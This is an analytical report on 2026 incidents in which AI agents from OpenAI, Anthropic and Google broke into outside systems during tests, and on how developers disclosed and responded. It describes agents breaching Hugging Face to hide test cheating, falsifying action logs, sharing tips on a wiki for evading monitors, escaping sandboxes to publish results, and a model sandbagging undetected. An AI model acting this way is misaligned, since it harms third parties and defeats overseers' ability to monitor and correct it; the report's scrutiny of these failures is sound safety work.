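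In the same post, OpenAI claimed that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but OpenAI made this judgement after studying the incident in detail and using what it learned to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour in past runs. Monitors improved in this way may still miss future incidents.

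### The METR and Redwood review

The only published outside investigation is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which appeared alongside OpenAI's report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

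OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data.

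OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much broader set, and they revised their account substantially. If the review had ended after the two days originally planned, it would have relied on a small sample chosen by the company under investigation.

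Accounts differ on which dates the review covered. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of his own work, both give 7 to 13 July. According to the review, OpenAI set the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts that the investigators read date from 7 July or later. They saw one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the crashed service. The review therefore provides strong evidence about only the last seven days of the 18-day period.

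The period leaves out important events at both ends. OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start because that was when a model first gained administrator access to the internal service, but this excludes the internal team's sighting a month earlier. The end date excludes the agents' further compromise of OpenAI's systems between 13 and 19 July.

#### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but took part anyway, while a few agents refused.

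Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents entered Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. OpenAI had said in July that the models were trying to steal the answers, but the investigators found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding the message board. Their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to check how they had got each answer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed the test without the intrusion.

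This motive is more worrying than stealing answers, because the agents were looking for ways to hide their cheating. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts, though every case was small and looked like an experiment. In the examples they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not the staff, but staff rely on the same records when they investigate.

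OpenAI's own documents differ on the motive. In its technical report, OpenAI still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but in its companion post, it acknowledged that most of the agents already had the right answer and were worried about the scorer. The review gives the clearer explanation and has the most detailed published evidence for it.

The review's three investigators, however, relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, because the transcripts were far too long for them to read. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but it missed a large amount of data in one case and played down an agent's plainly deceptive behaviour in another. The investigators checked what they could and found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. Their broad findings, such as the number of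 agents involved, are probably more reliable than their accounts of what particular agents were trying to do.

#### What they agreed not to investigate

The review answers seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question to be included.

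By agreement, the investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise went, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They had not seen OpenAI's technical report before publication, and it was not their job to check its claims.

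These limits matter most for establishing who knew what, and when. The review can confirm what agents did from 7 to 13 July, but not when OpenAI's staff noticed, whom they told, or why the evaluation continued after 27 June. The evidence on those points comes from OpenAI. Hugging Face can confirm parts of the account, such as the contact on 20 July, but it cannot know what happened inside OpenAI in May and June. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the most damaging dates in the chronology itself.

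OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the review. The investigators therefore included a statement that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had marked a removal. OpenAI also limited how many passages of the models' raw reasoning the investigators could quote, so they paraphrased others.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that a harsh review might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this concern affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stood by their conclusions and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

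A commenter on LessWrong's page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and suggested requiring this for serious incidents if companies would not agree to it.

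Both views are reasonable. The investigators learned things that no outsider could have learned without OpenAI's cooperation, and they corrected the company's explanation of the motive. But OpenAI chose the people who investigated its own accident, agreed the questions with them and controlled what they could publish. An honest investigation on those terms can still miss the most important failures if nobody asks the investigators to look for them.

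### What critics asked for

Critics began complaining about missing information soon after the first notice. On 24 July, Forlini (2026) quoted several of them in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted far more detail about the incident and more information about how AI companies use their models internally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, asked for a detailed transcript. Greenblatt, who would soon be one of the three outside investigators, posted 13 points to explore, including whether the models had colluded.

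OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the company was still trying to understand everything that had happened. A spokesperson promised a technical report once a review was complete, but gave no date. OpenAI published it 33 days later. That seems a reasonable time for an investigation of this size, especially since the company had released some findings along the way. But it could have published the simplest facts much sooner, such as that its alert had come on 19 July and that Hugging Face's staff had helped to identify the models.

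Schulman got only part of what he wanted. OpenAI and the investigators published excerpts from the agents' messages and reasoning, but outsiders have to rely on three people's reading of the full transcripts. Greenblatt got more of what he wanted, because he was able to investigate many of his own questions.

The August report drew new complaints. Forlini noted that it left out the exact prompt OpenAI had given the agents and, unlike Hugging Face's account, contained no code. OpenAI did not respond to her question about the prompt. She also noted that the report included none of the agents' messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at Black Hat, although the companion post quoted several others.

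The review provides some of the missing detail about the prompt. Wijk and colleagues found that the prompt limited each agent to one specified flaw and included a warning that it would fail the task if it used any other approach. That makes it harder to blame the intrusion on careless wording. The warning may even have encouraged the agents to conceal how they had found their answers. But without the full prompt, other researchers cannot repeat the test to see whether different wording would have prevented the behaviour.

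### OpenAI's new incident-response process

OpenAI's technical report includes plans for better isolation, monitoring and training, and for changes to how staff respond to warnings. The changes to how staff respond are the most relevant to the failures of May and June, because in both months no one stopped the models after someone noticed a problem. OpenAI also paused some of its training.

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned models to its existing response plan for AI safety incidents. It has four parts:

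- Set levels of severity, so that staff know which kinds of behaviour they must report to others in the company. Examples include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another organisation's security.
- Make sure that a warning reaches the right people, whether it comes from an automatic monitor or an employee.
- Name the safety, security and other teams that must take part in the response.
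- Establish who may stop a run, isolate a system, arrange for OpenAI to notify affected parties, and approve a restart.

Under these rules, the team that saw unauthorised internet access in May should have had to report it to people with the power to stop the training. The leaders who handled the July outage should also have known about the message board before they let the evaluations resume.

OpenAI's monitors now page researchers and security engineers when they classify a model's actions as misaligned or dangerous. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It eventually wants a system that shuts down severe cases automatically.

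On 19 July, the models kept running for more than five hours while staff investigated. The new rule sensibly reverses this by making uncertainty a reason to stop a run. Staff will sometimes interrupt an expensive run unnecessarily, but that harm is small compared with another intrusion.

However, the rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June. The responders knew the alert was genuine and still saw no need to stop the evaluation. The 30-minute limit would have forced a pause only if the alert had been classified as one of the most severe, and OpenAI was still developing its severity levels in August. It would be more reassuring if the company published those levels and showed how it would have classified each of its warnings from May to July.

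OpenAI has been less specific about notifying outsiders. Under the new procedure, someone is responsible for coordinating notices to affected parties "where appropriate", but OpenAI announced no deadline for sending them. The lack of a deadline did no harm in Hugging Face's case, because OpenAI contacted the company within hours of finding its credentials. A smaller victim with no evidence of its own would depend entirely on OpenAI choosing to warn it.

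## Other incidents disclosed from July to October 2026

After OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face, developers began searching their old test records for similar break-ins and found some. Most had happened months earlier, and several of the organisations involved learned of them only when a developer got in touch.

### An internal model that published its own results

On 20 July, the day OpenAI worked out that its models had entered Hugging Face, it also published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a different problem. OpenAI staff were using a model built to work alone for very long periods. When it met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models had given up.

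In one test, OpenAI had the model try to beat a public record for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post the results only to the company's Slack. The model instead spent an hour getting past the controls that blocked outside access, then submitted its results on GitHub, following the public project's instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but couldn't take the research back, because other participants had already seen the technique and used it. Several later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The submission was an unauthorised publication of OpenAI's research, but not really an intrusion, since outsiders are supposed to send results to that project.

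OpenAI noticed the behaviour because it was monitoring a small deployment. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole session rather than single actions, and then let some staff use the model again. OpenAI seems to have published this voluntarily, but it gave no dates for the incidents or the pause, so outsiders can't work out how long it waited.

OpenAI also wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. That may well be true of this model, but readers on 20 July could not have known that other OpenAI agents had spent part of those weeks inside Hugging Face's systems.

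### Anthropic's search of its test records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first notice, Anthropic began to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model Claude might have reached the internet. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and disclosed the break-ins publicly on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

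In each case, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise on a practice network that should have been closed but was connected to the internet. The consequences varied:

- Opus 4.7 entered a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It did this in four separate runs, recognised each time that the system was real, and never stopped for that reason.
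- Mythos 5 published malicious software in PyPI, a public registry of Python code. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing. Anthropic hadn't been able to reach the third by 30 July, though the company later said it had notified all affected parties. The count of three slightly understates how many were affected, because the malicious software ran on 14 systems besides the security company's scanner. Those may have been other automatic scanners, but their owners had still run an attacker's code.

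In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a set of tests with internet access that the first search had missed. They included a fourth break-in, which an early version of Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic disclosed it in September and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the four known cases again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

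Finding the known cases again is somewhat reassuring, but "similar or worse" does not rule out milder incidents. The review also relied on a Claude model to check the conduct of other Claude models. Anthropic had a concrete reason to worry about this, having found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because that model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation.

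#### A less comfortable explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they had no internet access, so they had arguably been reasonable to treat real companies as part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had changed its view. It had rerun the incidents from various points, varying the evidence available to the model. Making it clearer that the target was real didn't meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

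The reruns also undercut the most hopeful point in the July account, which was that the newest model had stopped by itself. In most reruns it carried on attacking, so the original outcome may have been luck. And Anthropic's September summary mentions that Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it entered. The July post had said nothing about deletion, which the owner of a database would care about far more than whether the model thought it was in a simulation. (Anthropic may have told the company privately.)

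Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written, and said it had done so because it wanted to disclose quickly. But it could have published just as quickly without explaining the models' motives, which the affected organisations didn't need to know. OpenAI made a similar mistake with Hugging Face when it announced that its models had been trying to steal test answers. In both cases, the later explanation reflected worse on the model.

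METR's investigation of the four cases should be a better check than the OpenAI investigation it took part in. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. At OpenAI, the investigators had six days on site and a fixed set of questions.

### Irregular, and who owed notice to whom

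All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside supplier. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but Irregular's test environment did have access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew of it until July. It also accepts that either company could have prevented the break-ins by checking the connections beforehand or reading the records more thoroughly afterwards.

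The companies whose systems Claude entered had no contract with Anthropic or Irregular, so no contract entitled them to a warning. They still needed one, and Anthropic was in the best position to give it because it could use the transcripts to identify which files the model had taken and which passwords needed changing. Irregular could have explained why the test network was open, but that wouldn't have helped a company clean up its servers.

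Irregular's most important duty was probably to warn its other clients. If a supplier runs similar tests for several developers, the same open connection may exist in all the tests, and only the supplier knows who those developers are. It can't warn them until it knows about the fault. Anthropic stopped its own tests on 23 July but says it formally notified Irregular on 27 July, when it also notified the victims. The two companies were cooperating on the review, so Irregular may have heard informally before then. If it didn't, another developer's model could have had access to an open network for four more days.

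PyPI had automatically removed the malicious software without knowing where it came from. Anthropic also gave PyPI's team the technical details needed to recognise the attack. This was useful because a registry like PyPI can trace who downloaded a file, which Anthropic may not be able to do.

Responsibility is simpler when the tester runs the model. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute, which had the records, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

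Anthropic has since required partners to meet certain conditions before running its unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. These conditions should reduce the risk of another open connection. A contract could also specify who warns outsiders after a break-in and how quickly.

### What outsiders found

OpenAI had known about one of its incidents for some time before others published it. DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years before roughly 17,000 posts appeared on it. Four researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history and published their findings on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

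AI agents had used the wiki to swap tips on cheating in tests, hacking, and hiding from human monitors. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. When the moderators started deleting pages in June, one agent left instructions for the others on a backup page. Fortune (2026) also reported that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to known OpenAI addresses looked at the site. This is consistent with OpenAI finding the problem in the summer and shutting it down, but the timing doesn't prove it.

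Anyone may edit the wiki, so the agents didn't break into anything. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* discusses whether such a case is a research result, a safety failure or an incident that the public should hear about, and notes that companies have a lot of discretion in deciding. Whichever it was, the moderators were cleaning up after OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI could have told them so in a short email. OpenAI published its framework for reporting misaligned behaviour 11 days after this admission.

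Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that researchers had linked the agents to 12 more websites. Between May and July, agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. They had also requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, and in the process had written someone's access key into a publicly readable log.

In September, an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal led Google to confirm publicly that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites.

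Outsiders can rarely attribute activity to AI agents as easily as on the German wiki, where the agents all but identified themselves. The research group Transluce was much more cautious when it attributed attempts on a Canadian site to AI agents. Outsiders can see the requests that reach a server, but the developer can also look up which model sent them and what it was trying to do.

### The Medicare portal

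On 18 June, an experimental OpenAI model was researching how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI meant it to use published statistics, but the model had trouble finding the figure and got into a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system.

According to OpenAI's statement of 28 September, the model ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the statement. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records. The damage was much smaller than at Hugging Face, but the case is more worrying in one respect, because the model was looking up a number about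 skin creams, while the Hugging Face agents were taking a hacking test.

OpenAI's models had reached three other Australian agencies in June, and these cases were less clear. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model using a public mapping tool received internal settings and logs. At the Victorian health department, agents retrieved survey statistics that may or may not have been meant for the public. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get past the access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public already.

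#### From the break-in to the announcement

In November, the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to build a detailed chronology. The dates below are in Australian time, which puts the break-in on 19 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
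|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the Medicare service | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia opens the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 22 September | It contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | The government makes the incident public | 97 |

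(The often-quoted figure of 84 days until the email combines the American date of the break-in with the Australian date of the email.)

OpenAI found the incident during a review of old training and test runs that it began after the Hugging Face incident. It may not have known about the incident for the first 54 days, but it then knew for at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. The government knew for the last 14 days before the public disclosure. It used some of that time to confirm the vulnerability and begin repairs, which is a good reason not to publish at once. It is harder to defend the nine days it took for the prime minister's office to hear of the email, or the 12 days Services Australia waited to contact OpenAI, which had offered a briefing in its first message.

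OpenAI made that slowness more likely by writing to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), drawing on the Guardian's reporting, describes a five-paragraph email that ended with "Best". OpenAI seems to have followed the normal practice for outsiders who find a vulnerability in a government website, but its own model had already exploited this one. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman earlier in September and said that Altman hadn't mentioned the incident.

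The email also said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned this after sending the email. Until it sent a correction, an agency that trusted the email had less reason to replace its passwords and keys.

#### The hearing of 6 October

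OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to apologise to a parliamentary committee on AI. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also said staff had considered the matter technical and looked for technical people to tell.

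Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the break-in might never have become public if OpenAI had not sent its email. This is the best point in OpenAI's favour, because the company could have kept the incident secret with little risk but chose to report it, though late and clumsily.

Kwon promised that OpenAI would now notify affected parties even before it fully understood an incident. This fills part of the gap in the framework OpenAI had published three weeks earlier, which set no deadline for complex cases, but it is a spoken promise and Kwon did not specify a number of days. He gave one encouraging example. OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and the week before the hearing it had warned the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government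 hacks ‘not good enough’*.

OpenAI was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025 to find older incidents. The review covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI had already notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. He said it would notify the authorities within days if it found any.

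### The delays compared

| Case | From break-in to notice | From the developer's discovery to notice | From break-in to public account | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | 88 to 117 days for the earliest | 3 days | 91 to 120 days for the earliest | Volunteered |
| Anthropic, January case | – | – | Seven to eight months | Volunteered |
| OpenAI, Medicare | 83 days | At least 29 days | 97 days | The government published after OpenAI's private notice |
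| OpenAI, German wiki | – | – | At least 66 days | Outside researchers |
| Google, three companies | – | – | About three to five months | Newspaper inquiry |

A dash means that the delay can't be worked out from the dates above. The wiki's delay is counted from the end of June, when the moderators were already deleting pages. In Anthropic's first row, the notice went to all three organisations on the same day but had reached only two of them when the company published.

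Anthropic was much faster than OpenAI was with Medicare, measured from when each developer discovered the break-in. The long delays measured from the break-in itself have more to do with monitoring. Anthropic monitored its test runs no better than OpenAI did, and neither company was checking closely enough to notice a break-in when it happened.

These disclosures were also not entirely voluntary. Anthropic searched its records because it had learned from OpenAI's notice what to look for, and OpenAI published that notice when Hugging Face already had evidence pointing to OpenAI. If Hugging Face had not caught the intruder, it's quite possible that nobody would yet have read the test records containing the Medicare case and Anthropic's four cases.

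### Cases missing from the table

The table can only include incidents that somebody found and published. OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations by early October, so most of the cases OpenAI knows about are missing from the table. Many of these may be minor, but outsiders can't tell.

It is a mistake to compare developers by their number of known incidents. Anthropic has four known incidents partly because it reviewed more than 141,000 old test runs and then disclosed a case that the review had missed. A company that kept poor records or never looked would have no known incidents and would appear safest.

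Outside researchers can correct for this only where agents leave public traces, such as a wiki's edit history. A break-in at a private server, like the payroll firm's, leaves no public record, and the owner may not know there is anything to look for. Services Australia didn't know, and neither did the two companies that Anthropic reached in July.

The missing cases also distort any trend in disclosure delays. A list made in October 2026 can include a break-in from late September only if someone disclosed it within weeks, so recent delays will always look short. Anthropic's January break-in would have been missing from every list made before September. OpenAI's 48-hour warning to New South Wales therefore can't show that developers in general have become faster at disclosing incidents.

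## Releases held back after the incidents, August to December 2026

While OpenAI and Anthropic were searching their old records for break-ins, they also had to decide how to handle new models that were better at breaking into computer systems. Between August and December 2026, both companies postponed training and restricted the release of models. OpenAI also shelved one model shortly before its planned launch.

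### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

On 7 August, 17 days after its first notice about Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. None of its models had reached that level before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls and expanded its tests of the safeguards. It said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

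OpenAI had taken the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex in February, but under its framework a Critical rating can also mean halting development.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, to improve the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls but held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted the main run on 28 August.

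On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical. Its announcement also described the safeguards and the restart of the large run four days earlier. Outsiders therefore had no chance to judge whether the safeguards were good enough before OpenAI resumed the run.

The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In separate tests led by experts, it broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system.

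OpenAI's definition of Critical mentions "many" well-protected systems, and the post described only a few. It was sensible not to wait for more examples.

### The safeguards that OpenAI relied on

OpenAI had to guard against two dangers: a customer might use Astra for an attack, or Astra might start one by itself.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and ran separate classifiers to catch those it did not refuse. The company set stricter limits for accounts it considered high-risk and looked for signs of abuse across several of their conversations. It also reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers and planned to add other defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

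To prevent Astra itself from misbehaving, OpenAI trained it to respect restrictions and stay within its authorised task. Whenever Astra uses tools for a customer, monitors check its written reasoning and actions and can stop it. A customer using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, may then get a chance to review the action, while a task sent through the API stops. OpenAI warned that the monitors would interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

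| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses forbidden cyber requests designed to get past its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Goes after the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard hacking exercise | 56% | Never |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks | – | About half as many flags as Sol |

A refusal rate of 91.5% is a large improvement, but refusals alone would not have been enough because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59% (over 99% for Sol). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI might close the account before the tenth.

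The second test was OpenAI's response to Hugging Face. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking in July, and gave the models tempting opportunities to attack the test's infrastructure. Astra took none of these opportunities and still solved some of the tasks. This is the most encouraging result in the table, but it is useful only if Astra behaves the same way outside tests.

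There was some reason to doubt that. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI asked it to do badly on purpose in an evaluation, it could do so undetected. It could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI noted that it had told Astra to evade the monitors in these tests, and that the model broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall. But monitoring was part of the argument for releasing Astra, and OpenAI knew that one of its main monitoring methods had become less reliable.

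The UK's AI Security Institute later reported a worse result from testing a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on the simulated software supply chain, hitting targets outside its task. Sol did this in 6.3% of runs. Both sets of results could be correct, because the tests were different and customers get Astra with the classifiers switched on. However, the institute's result undermines OpenAI's general claim that Astra stays within its authorised task better than Sol.

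OpenAI also claimed that the safeguards on its released products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. That may be true, but the agents escaped during a test in which OpenAI had deliberately switched some safeguards off. Better safeguards on released products would not prevent an escape from another test of that kind, so the stricter isolation that OpenAI added to its research systems is more relevant.

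OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI had declined to give a date, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. The release began 27 days after the warning that Astra might be Critical.

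### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

OpenAI had presented this quality as one of Astra's main improvements. A newer version can be more capable and still behave worse, so a developer can't assume that one model's safety case applies to the next, even when they share a name.

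The two models also presented different problems. OpenAI could reduce the danger from Astra's hacking ability by reserving the strongest functions for people it trusted. Vetting customers does much less to prevent harm from a model that exceeds its instructions. If a hospital technician asks such a model to update one server and it also changes the settings on a second, the second server could stop working even if the technician is honest and the hospital has passed every identity check.

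Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership decides whether to hold back a model, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The framework has no fixed pass mark for staying within scope, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or how much it would have to improve before OpenAI released it.

A developer can keep a model after shelving its release. OpenAI could train GPT-6.1 Astra further, build a successor from it or use it internally. Internal use would still carry some risk, since a model can exceed its authorised scope inside OpenAI's own systems, as the agents did in July.

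### OpenAI's September pause

The news about GPT-6.1 Astra came during a second, broader pause at OpenAI. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the affected training run. It also paused other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models.

OpenAI ended this pause after 11 days, resuming reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the resumption 22 days later, on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Until then, someone relying on OpenAI's September announcement would have thought the models were still on hold.

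OpenAI used the pause to move training and evaluation into environments without internet access. It then had teams of its own agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. They escaped from their test environments, moved between systems, communicated when they weren't supposed to, and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems before it resumed training.

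This was a much better use of the time than waiting. It also shows how poor the isolation had been two months after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said that it had found no way onto the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That doesn't rule out a difficult route that the monitors would miss, and difficulty is less reassuring when the models are getting better at finding such routes.

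OpenAI's attempt to contain its models also led to the release of a fix for a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The flaw could let an attacker run code on other people's systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. After OpenAI contacted them, they released the update and published a record of the flaw.

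On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had repaired every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the repairs.

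### Meta and Google

In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He cited the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, because companies could hold back individual models when they had a reason to.

That position is reasonable if each company notices its own problems in time, but in the summer's incidents, several developers learned about their models' break-ins only months later, when they searched old records. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) lists Meta among the companies whose models had escaped from test environments.

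Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access to it at first. A company may restrict a new model out of caution or because it lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone, so the restriction alone doesn't show that Google was being cautious. Any slowdown was brief, since Google released four frontier models in the Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google said the last of these, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents.

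### What Anthropic held back

At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks over the summer, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Like OpenAI's pauses, this was a response to earlier incidents, in this case two that had become public in late July.

The measures that Dario Amodei announced on 30 November were different, because he said that no incident had led to the main one. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), followed one from September that had called for slower progress across the industry. It described three measures that are easy to confuse:

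| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | For how long | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | The start of pre-training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Sale of current models |
| Release hold | The general release of new frontier models | Until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse | Sale of current models |
| Research wait | The use of a newly trained frontier model in work on making future models more capable | 14 days for each such model | Alignment, security and safety research |

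Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, when it learns from a huge collection of text and other data. A model that hasn't started pre-training doesn't exist yet, so Anthropic could not have released it in November. The release hold applies to models that are much further along.

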